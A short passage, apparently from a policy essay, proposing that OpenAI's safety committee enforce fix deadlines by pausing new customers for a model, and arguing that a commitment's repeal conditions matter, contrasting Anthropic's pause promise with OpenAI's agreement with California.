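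OpenAI's safety committee could adopt such a rule for the fixes it requires. If the company missed the date for a fix, it would have to stop adding customers to the model until it made the fix or the committee voted to waive the limit. This seems better than a bare deadline, because the committee could allow for a fix that was difficult but going well. It also seems better than requiring only an explanation, because the managers would no longer benefit if the committee did nothing.

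Who can repeal the rule may matter more than its wording. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody else had to agree. OpenAI can't end its agreement with California without the state's written consent, so a trigger in that agreement would be much harder to remove the week it first stopped a release.
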